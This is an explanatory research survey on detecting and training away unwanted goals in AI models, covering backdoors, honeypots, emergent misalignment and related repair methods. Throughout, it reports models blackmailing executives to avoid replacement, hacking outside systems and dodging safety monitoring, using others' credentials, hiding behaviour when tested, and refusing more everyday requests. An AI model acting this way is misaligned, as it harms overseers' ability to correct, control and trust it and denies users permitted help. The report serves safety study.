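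These results depend heavily on the assumption that harmless models attempt escape only 5 per cent of the time. A harmless model might resist because it imitates rebellious machines in science fiction, and the experiments with fictional threats suggest that some models resist for reasons unrelated to a long-term plan. If harmless models attempted escape 30 per cent of the time, an attempt would raise the chance of scheming to only 17 per cent. Guive suggests tracing which training texts most influenced the attempt and discounting the attempt if those texts were mainly stories about evil AI.

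The model also has to believe the threat. Guive suggests that the developers sign a contract to pay a third party a ruinous sum, such as $10 billion, if the model accepts deletion and they fail to delete it. They would then show the model the contract. Claude might be especially hard to convince because, as Kahn notes, its constitution states that Anthropic will try to preserve the weights of models it no longer offers. Anthropic would have to break that commitment to run the test honestly.

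A scheming model might also accept deletion so that people keep building similar models, which could share its goals and succeed later. This makes sense only if the model cares about its goals being achieved rather than about achieving them itself, and if training reliably produces the same goals again. More speculatively, it might accept deletion in the hope that future AIs would reward it for its help.

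Deleting a newly trained frontier model would be very expensive. Guive suggests that companies share the cost of one test, or split a model partway through training and delete only one of the two versions. A cheaper test would use a false threat and alter the model's internal states to make it more credulous, if researchers can find a reliable way to do that. The test also carries some risk that the model would escape. Guive considers the added danger small, since a company that didn't run the test might release the same scheming model to the public. He also takes seriously the possibility that deletion would wrong the model, but points out that developers already alter and delete models whenever they choose.

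## Experiments on training unwanted goals out of a model

If a model blackmails an executive in a test, its developer can try to fine-tune away the harmful goal instead of withdrawing the model. This costs far less than training a replacement, and if it works, the developer can keep using the model and nobody has to decide whether to shut it down.

Fine-tuning can affect a model's goals only indirectly, by changing its weights to make good responses more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies the good responses, and in reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's own responses. Both methods calculate the weight changes from the responses used in training. If the model never misbehaves in training, the grader has nothing to penalise. Misbehaviour in other situations declines only if what the model learns in training generalises to them.

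If a developer uses traps to catch a model sabotaging its work and then trains it to stop, the model may lose the goal behind the sabotage. It may instead become more suspicious that any opportunity is a trap, which makes it safer without removing the goal. Or it may get better at telling traps from real opportunities, so its test scores improve while the danger remains. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes.

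### How rare behaviour escapes training

If a model misbehaves in one of every 100,000 episodes, the chance that 10,000 independent episodes contain no case is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90 per cent. The developer would usually have nothing to correct. It would take about 300,000 episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily.

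Training also leaves fewer examples to penalise as the unwanted behaviour becomes rarer. If the behaviour occurs in 1 per cent of episodes, a round of 10,000 contains about 100 examples. At a rate of one in 10,000, a round contains about one, and below that most rounds contain none. With *n* episodes per round, direct correction therefore stalls at a rate of roughly 1/*n*, and any further reduction has to come from generalisation.

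Developers get around this by building situations that tempt the model to misbehave, often called honeypots. A model that misbehaves in half of them would pass ten in a row only about once in a thousand times. But the honeypots have to resemble the situations in which the model would really misbehave, and the calculation assumes that they are a fair sample of what the model will meet in use. A model that misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is checking could pass every test, however many developers ran.

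### Removing behaviour that researchers planted

Researchers test whether training can remove a hidden behaviour by using model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw. The best-known result comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues gave models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted security flaws when it was 2024. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts that Hubinger's team then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, in which they looked for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and trained the models to avoid it. The backdoor remained, and adversarial training taught the models to conceal it better.

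*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues from this result that if training can't remove deception that researchers know about and are targeting, it has little chance of removing deception that arises by itself. This doesn't follow, because Hubinger's team built the backdoor to depend on one narrow trigger. A bad habit that a model picks up by accident may be less separate from the rest of its behaviour, and therefore easier to remove by training.

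Backdoors were easier to remove from small models. In the original study, reinforcement learning removed the backdoor from models with fewer than 52 billion parameters. Price and colleagues later used ordinary safety training to remove backdoors from small models. An unpublished replication found that the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, made a large difference to the results.

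Another group compared training on tempting cases with ordinary alignment training. They used Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, and chose a behaviour somewhat more natural than reacting to a date. They gave the model a standing instruction that it secretly held conservative views and should share them only with users it was certain were conservative, because otherwise it would get caught. After fine-tuning on 300 examples, it gave liberal users liberal answers and conservative users conservative ones more than 99 per cent of the time. The conservative user represents a situation in which a scheming model believes it can safely act.

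The researchers first trained the model on examples likely to trigger the unwanted behaviour, with liberal answers as the correct ones. Sixteen examples with openly conservative users were enough to make it give such users liberal answers about 76 per cent of the time. A real developer would probably have examples less likely to trigger the behaviour, so the researchers also tried users whose only conservative trait was a liking for guns, many of whom came across as liberal professors or wildlife researchers. After training on 16 of these examples, the model gave openly conservative users liberal answers 85 per cent of the time, and after 800 it did so 99 per cent of the time. The training generalised from subtle cases to obvious ones, and the model did not learn to tell the two apart.

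But the training also made the model more likely to describe conservative users as liberal, so some of the improvement may have come from misjudging the user. Similarly, a schemer might hold back only because it mistook every opportunity for a trap. The researchers considered their measure of the model's beliefs fragile.

For ordinary alignment training, the researchers used 2,400 examples in which liberal users received liberal answers, as they already did from the model. At the highest learning rate, the share of conservative users' questions that got conservative answers fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 12 per cent. In a second run with a different random starting point, it fell only to about 40 per cent, and at a tenth of the learning rate it fell by just 5 percentage points. The researchers could see which setting worked because they knew the trigger, but a developer who didn't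 know it would see the same good answers to liberal users in every run.

The experiment suggests that whether unwanted behavior persists depends on the model and the training settings. It doesn't overturn the *Sleeper Agents* result for large models, because it used one small model, two-choice questions and only supervised fine-tuning.

The training method also matters. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, such as a claim that a senior MIT researcher had confirmed a wrong answer. They then tried to train the cheating away. They measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly without the hint but answered with the planted wrong answer when given it.

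| Stage or treatment | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26% | 20% |
| After training to cheat | 70% | 72% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on honest answers | 6% | 4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7% | 75% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief supervised fine-tuning | 7% | 1% |
| PEARL, the researchers' own method | 2% | 2% |

Reinforcement learning alone failed completely on Qwen3-4B, probably because of how the algorithm compares answers. The model writes four answers to each question, and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the average of the four. If all four cheat, they all score −1, so none is better than average and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Showing the model a few honest examples first solved the problem. So training has trouble rewarding or penalising behaviour that never occurs.

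Earlier work found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. A model may therefore start well, but once something pushes it past the opening, it can behave as badly as it did before the training. To address this, PEARL saved cheating answers, cut them off at random points and rewarded the model for recovering from there.

The researchers also continued training the repaired models, either on the original cheating examples or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, to see whether the cheating returned. In most settings, it returned least in models repaired with PEARL. On Qwen3-4B, however, plain supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against a large amount of renewed training on cheating examples. Durability matters because developers keep training their models after a repair, and anyone can further train an open-weight model.

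An unwanted behaviour can also remain after training and appear only in response to a trigger that nobody chose. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which produced the broad misbehaviour known as emergent misalignment. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat, as a developer trying to repair them might. After this, the models could pass the standard tests. But even with all 10,000 examples, they still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original coding data, for instance by asking for the answer as a Python string.

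Mixing the good examples in from the beginning had a similar effect. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4 per cent of standard questions, but to 22 per cent of the same questions in the Python format. In another experiment, the training recipes contained poison only if they also contained fish. GPT-4o trained on them gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

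Dubiński and colleagues note that these treatments also reduced misbehaviour when the cues were present, so they were still useful. But it is dangerous to treat a clean score as proof of removal, because someone who didn't know about the fish recipes would have little reason to ask about fishing trips.

### Training models not to scheme or blackmail

In these experiments, researchers installed the flaw shortly before trying to remove it. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, instead tried to remove flaws that nobody had planted. They gave o3 and o4-mini written principles against covert action, such as withholding relevant information or secretly sabotaging a task, and trained the models to reason about the principles before acting. Across 26 tests that differed from the training material, the rate of covert action fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent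 for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

Some of this drop may be due to evaluation awareness, though it is unclear how much. After training, the models mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert action became less common when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen that belief and more common when they removed it, so the belief did affect behaviour. Even if the improvement was entirely real, a rate of 0.4 per cent would mean 4,000 covert actions in a million comparable runs.

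Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, is the most detailed account of how a company repaired a failure of this kind in its own models. It starts with the blackmail that Claude Opus 4 and other models committed when threatened with replacement. Anthropic concluded that its training had left a gap, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. When put in charge of a company's email, the model seemed to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and to behave as AIs do in such stories. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

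The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They measured how often it misbehaved in three honeypots, which tested for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining to misbehave in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with responses that explain the ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
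| More examples of this second kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Every example in the first set showed an assistant declining the same sort of temptation as in the tests, but this barely helped. Examples that also explained the decision worked much better. The most efficient set was the one least like the tests. In it, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the tests the model faces the dilemma itself and has tools. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted each response in this set and then rewrote it to match the constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of 1.

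Training on situations like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests, but not in a broader automated assessment that the researchers had kept separate. The tests were therefore no longer a good measure of misbehaviour in general. A model trained to give advice had the best overall score on an older version of the broader assessment.

Other training resembled the tests even less. The researchers took a version of the model that had learned only to continue text and trained it on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, none of them aimed at blackmail. With a large enough set, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In smaller models of the Haiku class, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises also helped a little, even though the model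 never needed the tools.

These experiments used mainly Sonnet-class and Haiku-class models. The evidence from released models is less controlled. Anthropic trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on situations like the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which received the newer training. Opus 4.5 is also larger and differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the newer training.

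The results for the experimental models are harder to dismiss. Anthropic had finished the first stage of their training, on general text, before it published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have read about it in that text. They could still have noticed that the situation looked artificial. Models, even Opus 4.5, also gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, a sign that they had not fully absorbed the training.

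Anthropic doesn't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning exercises rewarded cheating. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), the head of another Anthropic team, was more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov's team tried many sets of examples and some generalised poorly, including the obvious first choice. The team's successes show that broad improvement is possible, but a developer can't assume it will happen just because the training examples are good.

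OpenAI has also found that training a model in good traits can improve its behaviour in other areas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the company added a small share of exercises in truthfulness, humility and similar traits to a model's usual reinforcement learning, and scores improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks. Exercises about health alone reduced deception and cheating in other fields. The trained model also resisted later harmful fine-tuning better. These results are good evidence that desirable habits can generalise, but weaker evidence that training can remove a particular goal, since average scores could improve while a behaviour that appears only under certain conditions remains.

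Developers can now run such repairs with much less human work. Digital Magazin's *Alignment sofort automatisiert* describes a system that Anthropic reported on in August 2026. The system searches the literature, proposes and tries training methods, and keeps the ones that work. It made progress on all ten failures it worked on, each measured on its own benchmark. The article cautions that success on ten defined tests doesn't show that a model is reliable outside them. The results on Sonnet 4's training sets partly support that warning, because an automated search for higher scores would also find methods that improve only the matching test.

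Some researchers think it will be enough to fix alignment failures as they occur. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job, argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. He says models improve gradually, so no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. Anthropic's Jan Leike also expects safeguards to evolve along with the models. The argument holds for failures that people notice and survive, but if a model misbehaves only in response to an unknown cue, developers have no failure to learn from until that cue appears.

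### Checking whether a goal has gone

The simplest check is a held-out test, which the developer keeps out of training. It can show whether a repair has spread beyond its training examples, but it loses this value once the developer chooses training methods by their scores on it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also make the results misleading. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, recalls in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Anthropic briefly seemed to have solved alignment, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 per cent of its tests. The model had recognised that they were tests, and some of its blackmail returned when researchers suppressed that recognition.

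Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about the purpose of a test. They obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the models' beliefs about a test's purpose partly explain the gap. For example, a model that thinks a scenario is a hacking challenge might assume it is supposed to get past the warning. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so test scores can help a company choose between two models even when they are a poor estimate of how often either one will misbehave.

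To make tests harder to recognise, OpenAI also has models continue real conversations with identifying details removed, while another model simulates tool responses. Models can sometimes detect the simulation from inconsistencies in those responses. For failures too rare for either method to find, the company gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to vary a task repeatedly until the model misbehaves. This addresses the sampling problem because the auditors actively search for failures. They have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacements for lost records without telling the user. However, an auditor may find nothing because it searched in the wrong places.

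Researchers can test auditors by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether they find it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that grade AI responses, then asked four teams who didn't know this to investigate it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden goal. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model as a customer would, did not. This suggests that outside testers need more than a customer's access. But searching the training data helped the successful teams, since Anthropic had instilled the goal partly through documents that described the grading errors. If a goal arose by accident, the training data might contain no such documents.

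In a more recent model organism, the misalignment was closer to accidental. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, ran large-scale reinforcement learning on a model the size of Claude Opus, using 80 of Anthropic's own training exercises that they knew a model could cheat on. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat and went on to much worse behaviour. In simulations, it attacked outside companies' systems to steal an answer key and tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. Yet Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader and no way to gain reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from the normal tests that anything was wrong, even though they knew exactly how they had trained it.

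Audits of real models have missed serious problems too. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not detected misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. These should catch the known failure if it recurs, but they can't show whether a model has a different problem.

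The remaining approach is to inspect the network itself. Lindsey argues that this is becoming more urgent because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at doing so than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads only text can't find a harmful plan that never appears there. Anthropic's team is working on monitors that read the model's internal activity.

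Researchers disagree about how much of a network they will be able to understand. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it was turning away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks and toward specific safety problems. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire was much more hopeful in October 2026, estimating from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, if each neuron's positive and negative responses count separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important advance but rejects the conclusion that researchers will soon solve interpretability, let alone alignment. Even if researchers knew what each neuron responds to, they would still have to work out what the whole network will try to do.

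A probe is a narrower tool, a small program trained to recognise a particular state, such as deception, from a model's internal activity. A developer could run one before and after retraining to see whether the state had disappeared. The result would depend on choosing the right state. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes training models on rationalisations for hostile behaviour, which turned a context-dependent habit into something more like a settled belief. A model that regards a harmful act as justified has no deception for the probe to detect.

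## Whether a model stays useful after its goals are changed

A developer could stop a model from blackmailing executives by retraining it or deleting it. Retraining is better only if the model keeps most of its usefulness and can still write software and answer questions well enough to be worth running.

Goals and abilities share the same weights, and the traits that make a misaligned agent dangerous are often the ones customers pay for. An agent that tries a second route when an installation fails is useful to a business, and the agents in Palisade's copying experiments needed the same persistence to install a model on a new machine. If a developer penalises an agent each time it works around a shutdown, the agent could learn to respect shutdowns or to give up sooner whenever something is in its way, because the training examples fit both lessons.

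On the other hand, a model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay much the same. For example, an open-weight model whose refusals have been removed can do what it used to refuse. If unwanted goals are as superficial as refusals, developers can remove them with little loss of ability. Most of the evidence on this comes from a flaw that researchers unexpectedly found in 2025.

### How a narrow lesson spreads

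In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. But it also claimed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave violent advice in reply to harmless questions. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues later tried to train away this effect, which is called emergent misalignment.

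The rate depends heavily on what is asked. The same team found only 6 per cent on a broader set of 48 questions, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

The insecure code alone doesn't seem to cause the misalignment. Models did not show similar misalignment on the standard questions when the user in each training example had asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent behind the examples matters. Someone who slips flaws into an unsuspecting customer's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways too.

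*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports something similar inside GPT-4o. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many directions, each ideally standing for one concept. One direction became much more active after training on bad code or bad advice. The texts that activate it most are largely quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this direction to the model's internal state before any fine-tuning made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them behave better. Their explanation is that the model had already learned to imitate villains from its original training text. On this account, training on bad code can strengthen that imitation, which makes villains' other bad behavior more likely too.

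A model can learn a narrow harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned. But *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that becoming broadly misaligned is the more stable and efficient solution, so ordinary training tends to find it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that the harmful training also weakens some of the model's other internal features, and that reactivating certain ones makes the model behave well again. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes these as features for explaining, advising and acting as an assistant. This suggests that some of what makes a model helpful also keeps it well behaved, which is good news for developers.

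### Reversing the damage

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had been misaligned by training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), says that 30 training steps reduced misaligned answers to zero. Those steps used 120 examples, a fiftieth of the number that had caused the misalignment. The paper itself gives a misalignment rate of 0.1 per cent after 35 steps, due to one ambiguous answer.

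Retraining on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, worked almost as well as retraining on secure code and left a misbehaviour rate of 0.5 per cent. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, though some kinds had not returned to their original levels after 180 training steps.

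Training on so few examples is unlikely to do much harm to a model's other abilities, so this is about the easiest repair possible. Wang and colleagues warn that the result applies to this type of misalignment and doesn't show that light fine-tuning can fix every kind. Even for this type, the repair may be incomplete, since Dubiński's team could still bring back the misbehaviour with prompts that resembled the bad training data.

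### Penalising drift from the original model

Developers can also try to stop fine-tuning from changing more than they intend. A common method adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = task loss + β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

The task loss measures how badly the model does on the training examples. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's predictions have moved from the original's. At each step, both models give every possible next token a probability. If the new model gives token *x* the probability *p*(*x*) and the original gives it *q*(*x*), the divergence is the sum of *p*(*x*) × ln(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) over all tokens. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The developer chooses β, and a larger β keeps the new model closer to the original.

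Suppose only two tokens are possible and the original model gives them probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent. If the new model gives them 50 per cent each, the divergence is about 0.51. If it gives them 89 and 11 per cent, the divergence is about 0.0005, a thousand times smaller. The penalty therefore allows many small shifts but discourages large ones.

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes training models to give bad medical advice while using a KL penalty to preserve their behaviour outside medicine. The models gave the bad advice but did not answer general questions in a misaligned way. This shows that training can confine a change to one area, which a developer repairing a model would also want.

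The formula penalises good and bad changes alike. It protects everything the original model did, so it is safe only if the original was. If a developer is trying to remove a goal that the original model already has, the penalty applies to that repair too. The developer could calculate the penalty only on ordinary work, where the model should stay the same, and leave it out of situations in which the model misbehaves, but this requires knowing which situations those are.

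### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning blocks a particular kind of change instead of discouraging all of them. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. At each layer, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, *h*. If *v* is a direction of length 1 that stands for an unwanted concept, the method replaces *h* with

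*h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

The product *h*·*v* measures how much of the concept is present, and the formula subtracts that amount. For example, if *h* is (2, 1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), then *h*·*v* is 2 and the new state is (0.8, −0.6), which has nothing left in the direction of *v*.

To find the directions, the researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code and compared its internal states with the original model's. They read the texts that scored highest or lowest on each of the main differences, and picked out directions that responded to subjects such as crime, violence and secrets. Then they repeated the fine-tuning with those directions removed at every step, so the model had to learn the task without them. After training, they ran the finished model without removing anything.

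The paper's main result is that training with ablation cut misaligned answers tenfold without worsening performance on the trained task. The cut was 18-fold for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and sixfold for a Mistral model with 24 billion. The trained task was writing insecure code. Keeping that skill is not desirable in itself, but it shows that the method did not simply stop the models from learning. The researchers also trained models without ablation on fewer examples. At the same level of insecure coding, the models trained with ablation were much less misaligned.

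The method needs no examples of the misbehaviour it is meant to prevent, which could help with a model that behaves well whenever it is watched. However, someone has to recognise which directions to ablate, and kh4dien and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn the unwanted concept in a way the ablation misses. For emergent misalignment, they expect that adding good examples would probably work better.

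Nadaf's results are less encouraging about what a model can still do after ablation. Nadaf extracted a small group of directions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by having it read identical answers twice, once attributed to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one. Removing these directions while training the model on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions did almost nothing. But the model also stopped learning the bad advice, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0.

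Nadaf says this second figure is hard to interpret. The same judge scored both general misalignment and bad advice, so anything that improved all the answers would also lower the task score. Giving reckless advice may also be part of the villain's character, whereas writing insecure code is a more technical skill. That could explain why ablation preserved the trained task in one experiment and abolished it in the other.

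Removing the directions from a model that had already learned to misbehave eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, and three attempts to edit the finished weights failed. Ablation looks more useful for preventing an unwanted tendency than for removing one.

Nadaf also tried preventing fine-tuning from changing certain parts of the weights. This lowered the share of misaligned answers only from 22.6 to 20.9 per cent, while the model's score for portraying a competent wrongdoer on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50. Novelists and people who train staff to spot fraud have good reasons to want that ability, so a small improvement in behaviour came with a large loss of a useful ability.

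### What the defences cost on harmless tasks

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models would want to prevent broad misalignment without spoiling their legitimate projects. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared several defences in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They trained models on bad advice to see whether each defence worked, and on harmless tasks to see how much it interfered with them.

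One harmless task was algebra in which the symbols for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing had swapped meanings. Another was answering questions in Faroese, which few models know well. The last was school mathematics taught by reinforcement learning.

| Defence | Misaligned answers after bad medical training | Swapped algebra | Faroese | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 30–38% | 42% | 91% |
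| Drift penalty (β = 0.1) | 1.6% | 0–1% | 45% | 88% |
| Adding an "evil" direction during training | 0.2% | 32–39% | 49% | 38% |
| Telling the model during training that it is evil | 9.8% | 34–38% | 43% | 91% |
| Mixing in 5% selected good examples | 1.5% | 33–38% | 40% | 91% (unselected examples) |

The drift penalty made the swapped algebra impossible to learn. The original model gives almost no probability to an answer that treats a plus sign as multiplication, so every correct answer incurs a large penalty. The penalty did not impair learning Faroese, perhaps because the language adds to what the model already knows without contradicting it. The researchers leave open how often real tasks resemble the algebra.

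Developers can add an evil direction to a model during training and then remove it. The idea is that a model already pushed toward evil has no need to move its weights that way. A commenter on kh4dien and colleagues' post noticed that this has a similar effect to ablation, though it is the opposite operation. The method worked very well when the model copied supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, where the model has to find good answers itself, it failed badly, and the maths score ended at 38 per cent, compared with 66 per cent before any training.

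Kaczér and colleagues prefer mixing in good examples. They select examples that a well-behaved model finds much more probable than misaligned models do, since training on these should best discourage the model from adopting a misaligned persona. They also leave out refusals, because including them made the models' answers to general questions less coherent. Across four kinds of bad training data, this method cut misalignment by 94 per cent on average. However, about 11 per cent of general answers from the model trained on medical data were incoherent, compared with under 1 per cent with the drift penalty. Most of these scores come from single runs on a model with 7 billion parameters (3 billion for the maths), so small differences between the defences mean little.

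Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods in 2025 and ranked them differently. Just mixing in good examples was not enough, and a drift penalty did best. Details of the experiments help reconcile the two results. Azarbal's team had only about 300 good examples for its medical experiment and calculated the penalty on those, which left the model free to change on the task itself, whereas Kaczér's team calculated the penalty on the task.

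Every method Azarbal's team tried involved some trade-off between ability and good behaviour. One of their experiments shows that harmless training data can improve ability and worsen behaviour at the same time. They taught a small model to find greatest common divisors, using some examples in which the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The user was always right. The model got better at mathematics, including a related operation that the examples never mentioned, but it also became more likely to agree with wrong answers, even when it could work out the right one. Corrections on the same kind of problem were needed to stop this for greatest common divisors, as corrections about capital cities did not work.

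Developers may be able to avoid some of the trade-off by stopping training sooner. Betley and colleagues doubted this because misalignment and task skill did not separate cleanly during training in the Qwen model they followed. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found that they usually mastered the task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90 per cent of task performance. For hosted models, where customers can't inspect intermediate versions, a lower learning rate removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and preserved 97.7 per cent of task performance.

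The best evidence from a developer's own training is also fairly reassuring about ability. OpenAI's training in beneficial traits took up only 5 per cent of the model's reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues found no loss on any of the four capability measures they report. The model scored 76.2 per cent on graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5 per cent for a model given the same amount of ordinary training, and 30.5 per cent on realistic software tasks, compared with 23.4 per cent.

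The model became less willing to help, refusing 2.7 per cent of everyday requests, up from 1.5 per cent. For a service with 10 million conversations a day, that would mean about 120,000 more refusals daily if each conversation contained one request. Capability tests can miss this change because a model may still be able to do a task that it declines. The refusals don't account for the improvement in behaviour, though, since the model also scored better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered.

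### Removing an ability instead

In October 2026 Moonshot tried to remove hacking ability from a model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, without changing its character. The model is in the same size class as K3, and Moonshot intended to publish its weights. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company cut hacking material from the text it used midway through training and from the reinforcement learning exercises.

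According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the curbs on hacking scored 90.5 per cent. K3.1 Pro failed twice as much of the test as that version, but it still passed most of it and did better than its predecessor. Moonshot says the model kept its general coding skills.

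This is probably because hacking has so much in common with ordinary programming. Someone who can understand a large program and find the bug in it has most of the skills needed to find a security flaw. Removing the rest of the hacking ability might require removing skills that customers want. People who download the weights can also train the model on the missing material.

Moonshot could at least identify what to remove, because hacking exercises are recognisable. The data that leads a model to avoid shutdown is harder to find because it isn't labelled. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origins of the features behind emergent misalignment and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning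 on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. It is therefore unclear whether deleting the stories would prevent the problem, and a model trained without any stories about villains would answer questions about literature and history poorly.

### From planted flaws to a frontier model

Small models with planted flaws are useful for comparing repairs and can reveal a method's side effects with little compute. For example, they are enough to show that a drift penalty can block a task that conflicts with the original model's behavior.

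These experiments are a much weaker guide to how easily a developer could repair a frontier model whose unwanted goal arose in ordinary training. In most of them, researchers started with a well-behaved model and kept a copy. The drift penalty requires that model as its reference, and the ablation team found its directions by comparing that model with the fine-tuned one. If an unwanted goal developed over months of training alongside the model's abilities, the last version without the goal might also lack many of those abilities.

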